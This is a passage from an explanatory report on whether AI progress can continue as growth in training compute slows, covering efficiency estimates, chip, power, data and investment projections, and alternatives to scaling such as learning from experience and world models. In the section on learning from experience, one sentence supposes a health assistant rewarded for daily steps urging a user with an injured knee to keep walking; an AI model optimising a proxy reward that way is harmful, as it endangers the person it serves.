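where *C* is now capability, *A* is the quality of the methods and *T* is training compute. Researchers who assume this model estimate *A* by dividing capability by compute. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with a deliberately extreme alternative:

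*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Here "min" means the smaller of the two numbers, so better methods help only until *A* equals *T*. Some invented numbers show the difference:

| Methods (*A*) | Compute (*T*) | Capability in the usual model | Capability in the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |

With compute fixed at 10, capability in the alternative model cannot exceed 10 × 10 = 100, however good the methods become. In general, if compute stops growing at *T*, capability levels off at *T*^2.

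The last two rows also show how the usual calculation can mislead. In the alternative model, ten times the compute raises capability from 100 to 10,000 with no change in methods. A researcher who divided capability by compute would get 10 and then 100, and report a tenfold improvement in methods.

This result follows from the form of the equation, which Cunningham and colleagues did not fit to data. Gundlach's experiments support a milder claim, that a method's advantage grows gradually with compute. They do not show that better methods stop helping altogether at a fixed scale.

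### Whether a shortage of compute would redirect research

Cunningham and colleagues also offer a reply to the pessimistic reading of their model. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute each year. They had little reason to look for methods that would keep improving small training runs. Economists call this effect of incentives on which technologies people invent *directed technical change*. If compute became scarce for a long time, researchers might look for methods that make better use of a fixed amount, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

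The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, suggests that people can still find large savings in small runs when they look for them. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. That is much faster than the progress Patel and Han measured at 10^19 FLOP, though the measures differ, and training time also falls when code makes better use of the chips.

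Those savings are getting harder to find. METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) estimates that each further 1% improvement in the speedrun costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. At that price, doubling the speed would take about 70 such improvements and cost about $175,000, which is little for a large company. But the price would presumably rise as the easier improvements ran out. The contest also only speeds up training to a level that OpenAI reached in 2019, which is a different task from reaching a new level.

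A shortage of compute could also hinder the search for better methods. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method whose benefits grow with scale may look unimpressive in a small experiment, so researchers without much compute might never recognise it. Forethought adds that future progress could be slower or faster than the past suggests. Methods improved more slowly at fixed compute than earlier estimates implied, but today's much larger computers may allow researchers to use many methods that nobody has explored yet.

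### What this means for replacing growth in compute

In the example of fourfold growth in compute and threefold growth in efficiency, progress would fall to 44% of its former rate if compute stopped growing and the threefold gain continued. If the efficiency gain also fell to Patel and Han's 1.57 times, progress would fall to about 18% of its former rate (log 1.57/log 12). Researchers measured algorithmic progress while compute was growing, so the standard estimates don't show that better methods could replace that growth.

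Complete stagnation seems unlikely, though. Epoch AI reported in early 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. On the scale built by Ho, Denain and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 0.56 points above GPT-4.5, about a year's normal progress for the best models. According to an analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI put more effort into training a smaller model after pretraining. But GPT-5 also reasons at length before answering, so some of the compute saved in training is used at inference instead.

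Researchers could measure how much efficiency gains depend on scale by training models with methods from several years, each at several scales up to 10^22 FLOP or more. Cunningham and colleagues ask for efficiency estimates at several scales, and Epoch AI asks for larger experiments like Gundlach's. The results would show how strongly existing methods favour large scale, but not whether this is unavoidable or a result of what researchers were looking for.

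To separate those two explanations, an experiment would have to change the researchers' incentives:

1. Assign similar research teams at random to two groups, with the same total compute for experiments.
2. Ask one group for the best model it can train with a fixed, small budget, such as 10^19 FLOP. Ask the other for methods that will work best as the budget grows.
3. After a year or more, test every new method from both groups at every scale.

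If incentives explain the pattern, the group with the fixed budget should keep finding large gains at that budget. If good methods inherently need scale, that group's gains should shrink even though it is looking only for improvements at that budget, and the other group's methods should pull further ahead at each larger scale. Such a trial would be expensive, but AI agents could lower the cost by replacing some of the human researchers, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest for a related experiment on how far labour can substitute for compute.

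## Projections of chips, power, data and money

If better methods can't fully replace growth in compute, AI progress will depend heavily on how long that growth can last. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the source of the earlier figures of fivefold annual growth in training compute and about $500 million for the largest runs, projects that the next generation of models will cost $1 billion to $10 billion.

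Newer figures show the same growth. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020 and that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a $500 million run would be followed by one costing about $1.75 billion a year later, and one costing about $260 billion after five years. (The figure of $1.5 trillion given earlier assumed that chips would not get cheaper.)

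The most recent part of the trend is uncertain because companies publish little about their training runs. The largest run in an Epoch AI data summary is Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the largest runs grew fivefold per year from then, they would reach about 4 × 10^27 FLOP by November 2026.

### Where the growth comes from

A developer can increase training compute by spending more on chips, using chips that do more calculation per dollar, or training for longer. In *Trends in AI*, Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023. It found in a separate analysis that the largest training runs have lengthened 1.4-fold a year since 2020. To account for the rest of the fivefold annual growth in training compute, spending on chips must have grown about 2.4-fold a year, or 5/(1.49 × 1.4).

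| Source of growth | Increase per year | Share of growth (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| More spending on the machine | 2.4 times | 54% |
| More performance per dollar | 1.49 times | 25% |
| Longer runs | 1.4 times | 21% |

The split is approximate because the rates cover different periods, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs. The previous *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also concluded that spending was the main cause, using older figures of fourfold annual growth in compute and 1.35-fold annual improvement in chips.

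Longer training runs will probably stop adding to compute growth before other factors do. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) calculates that the largest runs would last 16 months by 2030 if the trend continued. Epoch AI thinks runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and expects developers to reach that length around 2027.

In a simple model, very long training runs are a poor choice because they have to start with older chips and methods. Suppose better chips and methods together make each dollar 4.5 times as productive every year (1.49 × 3), and a developer needs a model by a fixed date. A run of *T* years has to start *T* years before that date, so its effective compute is proportional to *T* × 4.5^(−*T*). This is highest when *T* is 1/ln 4.5, or about eight months. A 16-month run would have about a quarter less effective compute than an eight-month run.

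If training runs stopped getting longer, growth in training compute would fall to about 3.6-fold a year, unless developers added chips faster or trained across more data centres. If spending also stopped rising, growth would come only from better chips, and a fivefold increase would take four years instead of one.

Spending can keep rising for a while, partly because the leading companies can take a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15% to 20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. If they start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, they will have about 80% of the total within five years.

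After that, they could grow only as fast as the world total. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold growth would then require worldwide investment to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Just doubling each year would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks such investment would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

### Why larger projects take longer

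In an article from 2025, Epoch AI argued that growth in compute would slow even if investors remained interested. Nobody knows what a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, so investors are unlikely to pay for it all at once. They will probably pay for something like a tenfold increase, see what the resulting products earn, and then decide whether to continue. But each stage takes longer than the last, because larger projects depend on slower kinds of construction:

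| Main task | Investment in compute | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

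Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to *lead time*, the delay between planning a project and using the result. Later in the same article, Epoch AI implies eight months and calls four plausible. OpenAI then had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this to about 2035.

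The argument applies mainly to a company's total compute. Epoch AI expected training runs to keep growing fivefold a year for another one or two years, because companies could use a larger share of their compute for training.

Companies can sometimes build much faster. xAI completed its first Colossus data centre, with over 100,000 chips, in 122 days. OpenAI's spending also hadn't slowed by 2026. Its president testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute that year, three times as much as in 2025. That doesn't refute the argument, since OpenAI mostly rents its compute and could expand by renting capacity that others had already built. The largest delays in the table also apply to projects bigger than any yet completed.

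### Nesov's projection to 2050

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling, made a more detailed projection in 2025. Nesov estimated the speed and cost of the largest training systems and extended the trend:

| Year | Chips | Speed (FLOP per second) | Cost of the system | Compute for one training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 | 7.2 × 10^18 | | 2 × 10^25 |
| 2024 | 100,000 | 1 × 10^20 | $4–5 billion | 3 × 10^26 |
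| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 | 1.1 × 10^21 | $22–28 billion | 4 × 10^27 |
| 2028 | | 1.5 × 10^22 | $140 billion | 5 × 10^28 |
| 2030 | | | $770 billion | |

Speed rose about 160-fold from 2022 to 2026, or 3.55-fold a year, while cost rose about 2.35-fold a year. Nesov considered a cost of $140 billion in 2028 barely plausible and $770 billion in 2030 out of reach unless AI had become far more capable by then. If budgets stopped growing, speed would rise only as fast as chip performance per dollar, which Nesov put at 1.4-fold a year. Speed would rise 2,000-fold in the six years to 2028, but at that slower rate the next 2,000-fold increase would take about 22.6 years (log 2,000/log 1.4), until about 2050. With Epoch AI's newer figure of 1.49-fold a year, it would take about 19 years.

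In the discussion that followed, Nesov and others considered what might change the date. Competition could reduce Nvidia's profit on each chip, but Nesov calculated that this would bring the date forward by at most about three years. If budgets kept growing by 10% a year, the second increase would arrive around 2045. But chip companies pay for research out of their sales, so chips might improve more slowly once spending levelled off.

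The projection for 2026 has held up well. xAI's Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, or about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP per second. The figure for 2028 looks harder to reach. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. That is a quarter of the speed in Nesov's table, although developers can also train across several sites.

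Nesov projected a long slowdown if AI does not become a transformative commercial success. Nesov did not particularly expect AI to fall short of that, but could not rule it out.

### Electricity, memory and chip packaging

In November 2026 the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that data centres would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). That is about twice the 485 TWh they used in 2025. Earlier in 2026, the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projected 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity use.

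The world could therefore power even a very large training run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the largest runs in 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts (GW). Drawing 16 GW all year would use 140 TWh, about 14% of the electricity the IEA projects for all data centres.

The difficulty is delivering that much power to particular places soon enough. According to Eastmoney's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026), the IEA found that fewer than 100 large AI projects would together need 50 GW, about as much as Britain's peak demand. In some major markets, the planned data centres would need more power than the grid now supplies at its peak, though some of these projects will never go ahead.

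More than 2,500 GW of projects worldwide are waiting for a grid connection, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. The queue also includes wind and solar farms and batteries, so most of it is not demand from AI. The IEA thinks better grid equipment and more flexible rules could make room for up to 1,600 GW in the near term.

Developers can avoid the queue by generating their own electricity from gas. But the IEA calculates that a reliable supply requires generating capacity 30% to 70% above the data centre's demand, and gas turbines are also scarce. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas power for data centres by 2030.

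AI chips need *high-bandwidth memory*, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy, and the IEA expects it to remain scarce until at least the end of 2027. *Packaging*, the step that joins processors and memory into one unit, has also held back production. In the 2025 discussion of Nesov's projection, one participant estimated that AI chips took up only 5% to 10% of the most advanced production at TSMC, their main manufacturer, and said that packaging and memory limited how fast output could grow. The IEA reports that bottlenecks in advanced chip manufacturing have worsened since April 2025.

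The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that chip production is unlikely to limit the largest training runs before 2030 if they keep growing at current rates. It cites a study which found that a run with 100,000 times GPT-4's compute would be possible by then, while the existing trend required only 10,000 times. But at fivefold growth a year, compute would increase about 78,000 times from 2023 to 2030, which is much closer to the possible maximum.

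### What companies are spending

The largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expected that to rise by another 75% in 2026, to about $700 billion. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that worldwide investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year. This spending already took up most of the operating profits of the cloud companies leading the expansion, so further growth depends increasingly on outside investors.

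Anthropic has expanded especially quickly. According to Epoch AI, it agreed in 2026 to rent all of xAI's first Colossus data centre and part of the second for up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on compute in all of 2025. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was approaching $45 billion by May.

This growth suggests that Nesov's limit on budgets may be too low. Nesov assumed that an AI company whose product was only mildly useful to everyone might bring in about $100 billion a year, like today's technology giants. Anthropic's revenue would have to grow about 2.2-fold from $45 billion to reach that level. It more than tripled in the first quarter, though Epoch AI considers that pace almost certainly unsustainable.

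When suppliers cannot expand, more spending does not immediately produce more compute. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in early 2026, so some of the extra money went to higher prices instead of more compute.

### Running out of text

Estimates of the amount of available text differ widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text on the public internet. Longterm Wiki lists an Epoch AI estimate of about 300 trillion, which developers would use up between 2026 and 2032. Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on 36 trillion tokens and Meta trained Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion, so the lower figure can't include everything developers find useful. However, such datasets can also contain images or AI-generated text.

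Nesov calculated how much text future models would need. If training compute is *C* = 6 × *N* × *D* and the best ratio of tokens to parameters is *r*, the number of tokens is

*D* = √(*rC*/6)

For Chinchilla, the best ratio of training tokens to parameters, *r*, was about 20. Meta later found a best ratio of about 40 for a larger model. Mixture-of-experts models need still more text for each parameter they use. A model that uses 1/32 of its parameters at a time needs about six times as much text per parameter used as an ordinary model, which raises the ratio to about 240.

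| Training compute | Tokens needed at 20 per parameter | Tokens needed at 240 per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^27 FLOP (Nesov's figure for 2026) | 115 trillion | 400 trillion |
| 5 × 10^28 FLOP (Nesov's figure for 2028) | 410 trillion | 1,400 trillion |

A developer with 40 trillion tokens would have to use them 10 times to reach 400 trillion, and 35 times to reach 1,400 trillion. An experiment published in May 2023 found that using the same text about five times was nearly as good as having five times as much new text, and that using it up to 15 times still helped somewhat. Repeating good text could be better than adding worse text. But the experiment used datasets of less than a trillion tokens. Much larger datasets may already contain the same facts many times in different words, in which case repetition might help less.

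Training would continue despite a shortage of text. Developers could use less sparse models, which need fewer tokens, or train larger models on the text they have, though either choice would make their compute less productive. They could also use images and video, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates could supply far more tokens than text. However, a frame of video usually carries less meaning than a paragraph, and developers would need new techniques to train models on it efficiently.

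*Synthetic data*, which AI models generate, works best where a program can check the answers. AlphaGo Zero learned from games against itself, and reasoning models have learned from millions of checked solutions. In principle, a developer could use a trained model's checked solutions to build a better base model, apply reinforcement learning to it, and repeat the process.

The evidence for synthetic data is less encouraging in creative writing, strategic planning and scientific hypotheses, where answers are hard to check. Training models on unchecked AI output can cause *model collapse*, in which errors build up from one generation to the next. Developers could train separate models to check such answers, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this approach as largely theoretical. Synthetic data is therefore a better substitute for human text in mathematics and programming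 than in most other fields.

### Whether efficiency must keep doubling

If money, power and chips grow more slowly, developers will need to get more from each unit. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, argued in March that this is a condition of continued progress. Lu distinguishes *logical compute*, the calculation that a standard version of the model would need, from the physical resources used to carry it out:

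energy used = logical compute/efficiency

A model's loss falls as a power of logical compute, so each further improvement multiplies the energy needed unless efficiency also rises. Efficiency here includes better chips, less precise arithmetic, sparse models and better software.

Lu then supposes that a developer uses the same amount of energy every year while efficiency doubles *β* times a year. After *t* years, the share of the reducible loss that remains is

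(1 + (2^(*βt*) − 1)/(*β* ln 2))^(−*κ*)

where *κ* is the exponent in the scaling law. Lu uses 0.063 for this exponent, whereas Pearce and Song's calculation gave 0.178. The choice makes a large difference to the result after ten years:

| How often efficiency doubles | Fall in reducible loss, *κ* = 0.063 | Fall in reducible loss, *κ* = 0.178 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 14% | 35% |
| Every two years | 25% | 55% |
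| Every 16 months | 31% | 65% |

The claim follows from assuming a fixed energy budget. Companies have so far relied heavily on larger budgets, and Lu accepts that these can provide part of the improvement. But budgets can't keep multiplying forever, so the argument is stronger over longer periods.

It does not show that the doublings will continue. Lu's examples range from one efficiency doubling every 16 months, for an image-recognition task, to about four a year, for the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance. The second figure measures the cost of using an existing ability, not of reaching a new one.

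### Hard limits and slower growth

A hard limit is one that more money and time cannot remove. The stock of existing human text comes closest, because people write new text far more slowly than developers have expanded their datasets. Shortages of memory, power and factories mostly limit how fast compute can grow.

Compute would keep growing for years even if spending stopped rising. Suppose the world's stock of AI compute has just tripled in a year, and buyers then spend the same amount every year on chips that improve 1.49-fold annually. Ignoring chips that wear out, the stock would grow 2.0-fold in the first year, 1.7-fold in the second and 1.6-fold in the third, and annual growth would gradually approach 1.49-fold. Growth would slow severely, but the stock would still be nearly six times as large after three years.

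Forecasters have expected a slowdown before. In 2022 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, predicted that growth in training compute would soon slow and said the slowdown might already have begun. Its reasons were that training was expensive, AI chips were in limited supply, and data traffic between thousands of processors was hard to manage.

CSET noted that one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times as much compute as a leading model of 2012, which is about 5.3-fold growth a year. Compute has kept growing about fivefold a year since 2020, so the predicted slowdown did not come. Both rates are slower than OpenAI's 2018 estimate of a doubling every 3.4 months, but that estimate covered an unusually fast period.

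The three obstacles were real, but companies paid to overcome them. They spent far more on training, chipmakers expanded production, and engineers learned to run more than 100,000 chips together. CSET also expected researchers to move from brute force to systems for particular applications, such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. Some did, but most of the new money went into larger general-purpose models.

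## Expert opinion and the proposed replacements for scaling

CSET's mistaken forecast came from specialists who knew the obstacles well but misjudged how companies would respond. Expert opinion is weaker evidence than an experiment, but it is still useful because researchers know about unpublished ideas and failures. Two recent reports collected expert opinion in different ways.

### What researchers think of scaling

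The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked 24 experienced researchers to write a report on the future of the field. For the report, AAAI (2025) surveyed its community and received 475 responses. About 67% of respondents worked mainly at universities and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. TechSpot reported that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses human cognition.

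The result shows that doubt was common among academic researchers, but it is a rough measure. Respondents volunteered and chose which topics to answer questions about. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, for example, so the 76% may be a share of far fewer than 475 people. "Unlikely" could mean a 5% chance to one respondent and 30% to another. The question was also only about whether scaling would be enough for AGI, so someone who expected ten more years of large gains from scaling could still have answered "very unlikely".

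In AAAI's survey, 61.8% of respondents said that symbolic techniques, an older approach that uses explicit rules and logic, would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning. The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 don't clearly fit that estimate, because neural networks did much of the work of finding them, while Lean, a purely symbolic program, checked every step.

The other report comes from AI100, a Stanford University study in which a panel of experts answers the same 12 questions every five years. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) describes the latest panel, which had 12 members and published its findings in November 2026. The computer scientist Michael Wooldridge chaired it. According to *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026), the panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years but finds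 that it is running into data and compute constraints, which are moving the frontier towards reasoning and inference compute. Constantin reports that the panel expects future progress to come from better algorithms, smaller models and letting models reason for longer.

A panel of 12 can weigh evidence more carefully than survey respondents can, but it is too small to show how common a view is. The two reports are also not fully independent, because Wooldridge also sat on the AAAI panel and Peter Norvig, an AI100 panellist, contributed to AAAI's chapter on AGI. Sara Hooker, another AI100 panellist, has a company that aims to build AI that needs less computing power. Moving to longer reasoning would still rely on brute force, though in a different form.

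Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026), the announcement of a talk by Wooldridge, says that AI insiders underestimated how far scaling the transformer would go.

### Learning from far fewer examples

Ilya Sutskever calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that a second age of research was beginning, "just with big computers". He said companies had liked scaling as a low-risk investment because more data and compute reliably gave a better model, whereas nobody can promise what a research team will find. But pretraining data is finite, so developers would eventually need a different approach.

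Some listeners took this to mean that scaling was over. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) reports that Sutskever clarified three days later that current methods would keep bringing improvements without stalling, but that "something important" would still be missing.

Sutskever thinks models lack the human ability to generalise, or to apply what one has learned to new situations. A model can do very well on difficult tests, yet fix a bug in a program by introducing a second one, then fix the second by restoring the first. He compares such models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours. A student who does well after only 100 hours will probably have the better career. Developers may be making the problem worse by designing reinforcement learning tasks that resemble the tests on which they want high scores.

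Sutskever keeps the main proposal secret but has discussed one component, a *value function*, which estimates how well an attempt is going before it ends. AlphaGo's value network was an example. In the usual training of reasoning models, the only feedback is a grade for the finished solution. If a model spends 1,000 steps on a hopeless approach, a value function could penalise the decision that led there as soon as the failure became clear. Sutskever expects this to make reinforcement learning more efficient, but thinks the present method could achieve the same results more slowly.

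By a rough calculation, a model learns little from a pass-or-fail grade. The grade carries one bit of information if the model succeeds half the time, and 0.08 bits on average if it succeeds 1% of the time, however long the attempt was. In pretraining, a model with an average loss of 2 gets about 2.9 bits from every token, or 29,000 bits from a text of 10,000 tokens. Most of those bits are probably trivial details, but the text still provides far more information than a grade.

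Other researchers have published results on learning language from less text. The BabyLM Challenge is a contest to train language models on at most 100 million words, roughly the most a child hears by age 13. Warstadt and colleagues (2023) report in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* that the winning entries outperformed models trained on trillions of words. But the contest tested grammar and basic language understanding, not the broad abilities that Sutskever wants.

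One objection is that people only appear to learn from few examples, because evolution has already given them much of what they need. A teenager who learns to drive in ten hours starts with excellent vision and a sense of how objects move. Sutskever replies that people also learn mathematics and programming quickly, although these are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them.

A method that needs less data may still need a great deal of compute. In the second BabyLM contest, Hu and colleagues (2024) found a strong relationship between training compute and performance, even though every entrant had the same limit on text. Judging by the human brain, training could need less compute than it does today. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) judged that 10^15 FLOP per second was probably enough, with a plausible range of 10^13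 to 10^17. Fifteen years is about 4.7 × 10^8 seconds, so a brain would use about 5 × 10^23 FLOP by the age of 15, or 5 × 10^25 at the top of the range. Training Grok 4 took ten times the higher figure. The comparison leaves out evolution, and Sutskever has raised the possibility that neurons compute more than people think.

### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton want AI systems to learn mainly from the results of their own actions. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that developers are running out of good human data, and that such data cannot contain discoveries people have not made. An assistant trained on the ideas of 300 years ago might reason well using Newton's mechanics but would still have to do experiments to get beyond it.

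Silver and Sutton propose four changes:

- An agent would learn from a continuous stream of experience lasting months or years, instead of from short, separate conversations.
- It would act on its surroundings and observe them directly, as well as exchanging text with people.
- Its rewards would come from measured results, such as exam marks or a patient's resting heart rate, instead of someone's opinion of its answer.
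- It would plan by predicting the consequences of its actions, and would be free to reason in ways that people do not.

Their main example is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which learned to write proofs that a computer can check. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning. In 2024, it and another DeepMind system together solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal.

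This proposal follows from Sutton's view of language models. In a podcast interview in September 2025, Sutton argued that they learn to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen in the world, and that they have no real goal. Sutton was unsure whether to count them as an example of the bitter lesson, because they use enormous amounts of compute but also absorb enormous amounts of human knowledge. Sutton expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of a method that relies on human knowledge being surpassed. Sutton thus criticizes the leading form of brute force, but would replace it with a method that could use even more compute.

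AlphaProof had a perfect checker, and its attempts took little time. Most experience outside mathematics and programming takes longer to gather. If a drug takes six months to show an effect, each patient provides at most two results a year, and faster chips do not change that. Measured rewards can also be misleading. A health assistant that learned to increase its user's daily steps might encourage someone with an injured knee to keep walking. Silver and Sutton suggest that users' feedback could correct the choice of measurements, though this makes the system depend on human judgement again.

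Learning from experience would require large amounts of compute wherever a computer can generate the experience. AlphaProof, for example, generated about 1,000 proofs for every human proof it started with. In medicine or business, the main constraint would more likely be a shortage of time and real events.

### Learning after deployment

A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after release, though it can use what a customer says during a conversation or notes that its harness has saved. An employee who makes a mistake on Monday will usually avoid it on Friday, but a model may repeat it unless someone adds the correction to its instructions. The Decoder lists the inability to learn continuously among the faults that the AAAI panel identified, along with weak long-term planning and the lack of a structured memory of past events.

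Sutskever's plan depends on *continual learning*, which would let a model keep changing as it works. The product would resemble an exceptionally gifted 15-year-old who knows fairly little at first but can learn any job through trial and error.

Continuing to train the model on each new experience, the obvious method, causes two problems. One is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which learning something new damages what the network learned earlier. The other is that the network gradually loses its ability to learn. Sutton and other researchers demonstrated the second problem in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2023) by training a network on a long series of tasks, each of which was to distinguish two kinds of object in photographs. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a simple linear model.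 Regularly resetting a few of the network's least-used units prevented the decline.

In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads a passage, writes its own study notes and updates its parameters by training on them. It then answers questions about the passage without seeing it again. The model answered 33.5% of questions correctly after training on the passage alone, and 47.0% after training on its notes as well. But it forgot earlier passages as it learned new ones.

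Saved notes may be good enough. On ARC-AGI-3, preserving GPT-6.2's reasoning between moves raised its score considerably without changing its parameters. But those games are short, and it is harder to store years of experience as text and find the right part when needed. Changing the parameters also has a practical disadvantage, because a developer's pre-release test results may no longer apply once the model has learned from thousands of customers.

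Each update would need very little compute compared with pretraining, but running the updated models might add a larger cost. Companies save money by running one model for everyone, and would lose some of those savings if each customer's version had different parameters. Combining what all the copies learned into one model would avoid this, but then training would never end.

### World models

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left in late 2025 to start a company. He has long argued that predicting text cannot teach a system enough about the physical world. He proposes instead a *world model*, which predicts how a situation will change after an action, so that an agent can compare plans before acting. A chess program has a perfect world model because the rules specify exactly what each move does, but a robot in a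 kitchen has to learn its model.

LeCun's design, set out in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), doesn't try to predict every pixel of a video. Nobody can predict how each leaf on a tree will move, and trying to would waste most of the network's capacity. It works as follows:

1. One network turns each image into a list of numbers that keeps the useful information and leaves out unpredictable detail.
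2. A second network predicts what this list will be after a particular action.
3. The system tries out many sequences of actions in this way and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal.
4. It performs the first action, looks at the real result and plans again.

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained such a model on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. The model could then control arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of its training data. Meta reported that it succeeded in 65% to 80% of attempts to pick up an unfamiliar object and put it somewhere else. Planning took 16 seconds per action, compared with about four minutes for a rival model that generated video images.

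LeCun has also argued that language models are bound to fail at long tasks. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being a fatal mistake, a text of 1,000 tokens has only a 37% chance of containing none (0.999^1,000). This argument assumes that a model cannot notice and correct its mistakes, but reasoning models often do. METR's finding that AI systems can complete tasks that take people up to 27 hours is strong evidence against this version of the argument. The robot results are encouraging for robotics, but they cover only a few seconds of simple movement and do not yet show that world models can replace language models in long projects.

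World models also improve with scale. Meta's model got better with more video, more parameters and longer training. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner and colleagues (2025) found that larger versions of their system, Dreamer, scored higher and needed less experience. LeCun's proposal therefore changes what the network predicts, but it probably doesn't change the need for compute.

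### Searching for programs

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, the designer of ARC-AGI, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. By this definition, a system that needs millions of examples of a task is not very intelligent, even if it learns to do the task perfectly. Chollet proposes *program synthesis*, in which a system searches for a short program that reproduces the few examples it has. If the program captures the right rule, it also works on new cases that look quite different from the examples.

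Searching for programs runs into the same combinatorial explosion that limited early chess programs. If a programming language has 50 operations, there are 50^10, or about 10^17, programs of ten steps. Chollet wants a neural network to suggest which operations are promising, much as AlphaGo's policy network suggested moves. With three suggestions at each step, only 3^10 programs remain, or about 59,000. But the search succeeds only if the right operation is among the three at every step. If the network includes it 95% of the time at each step, the search can find the right program in about 60% of cases (0.95^10). Shannon's selective chess programs could also discard the best move.

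Some of the best results on ARC-AGI have come from language models that write programs and test them against examples. Outside puzzles, the best-known result is from DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov and colleagues, 2025). In this system, language models suggest changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm requires.

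Program search works well when there is a test that separates good programs from bad ones. Many useful tasks have no such test, and some are hard to express as a short program. For example, nobody has written a compact rule for recognising a face. Chollet therefore proposes a combined system that uses neural networks for perception and intuition and programs for exact reasoning.

The compute required depends on how good the model's suggestions are. In 2024 the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write about 8,000 programs for each ARC-AGI puzzle, then kept the ones that fitted the examples. That is still brute force by the definition used here. Better models need fewer attempts, but training them also takes compute.

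### AI systems that do AI research

AlphaEvolve also found a change that cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by about 1%. This suggests another possible replacement for scaling, in which developers use AI systems to look for many new methods instead of relying on one.

In 2026 METR evaluated how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. Ajeya Cotra, known for forecasts of AI progress, discusses the evaluation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI*, whose title states the conclusion. Evidence from inside a leading laboratory is valuable because tests of separate skills do not measure how much AI speeds up a whole research project. But this evidence comes from a single company, and faster research does not necessarily mean faster progress.

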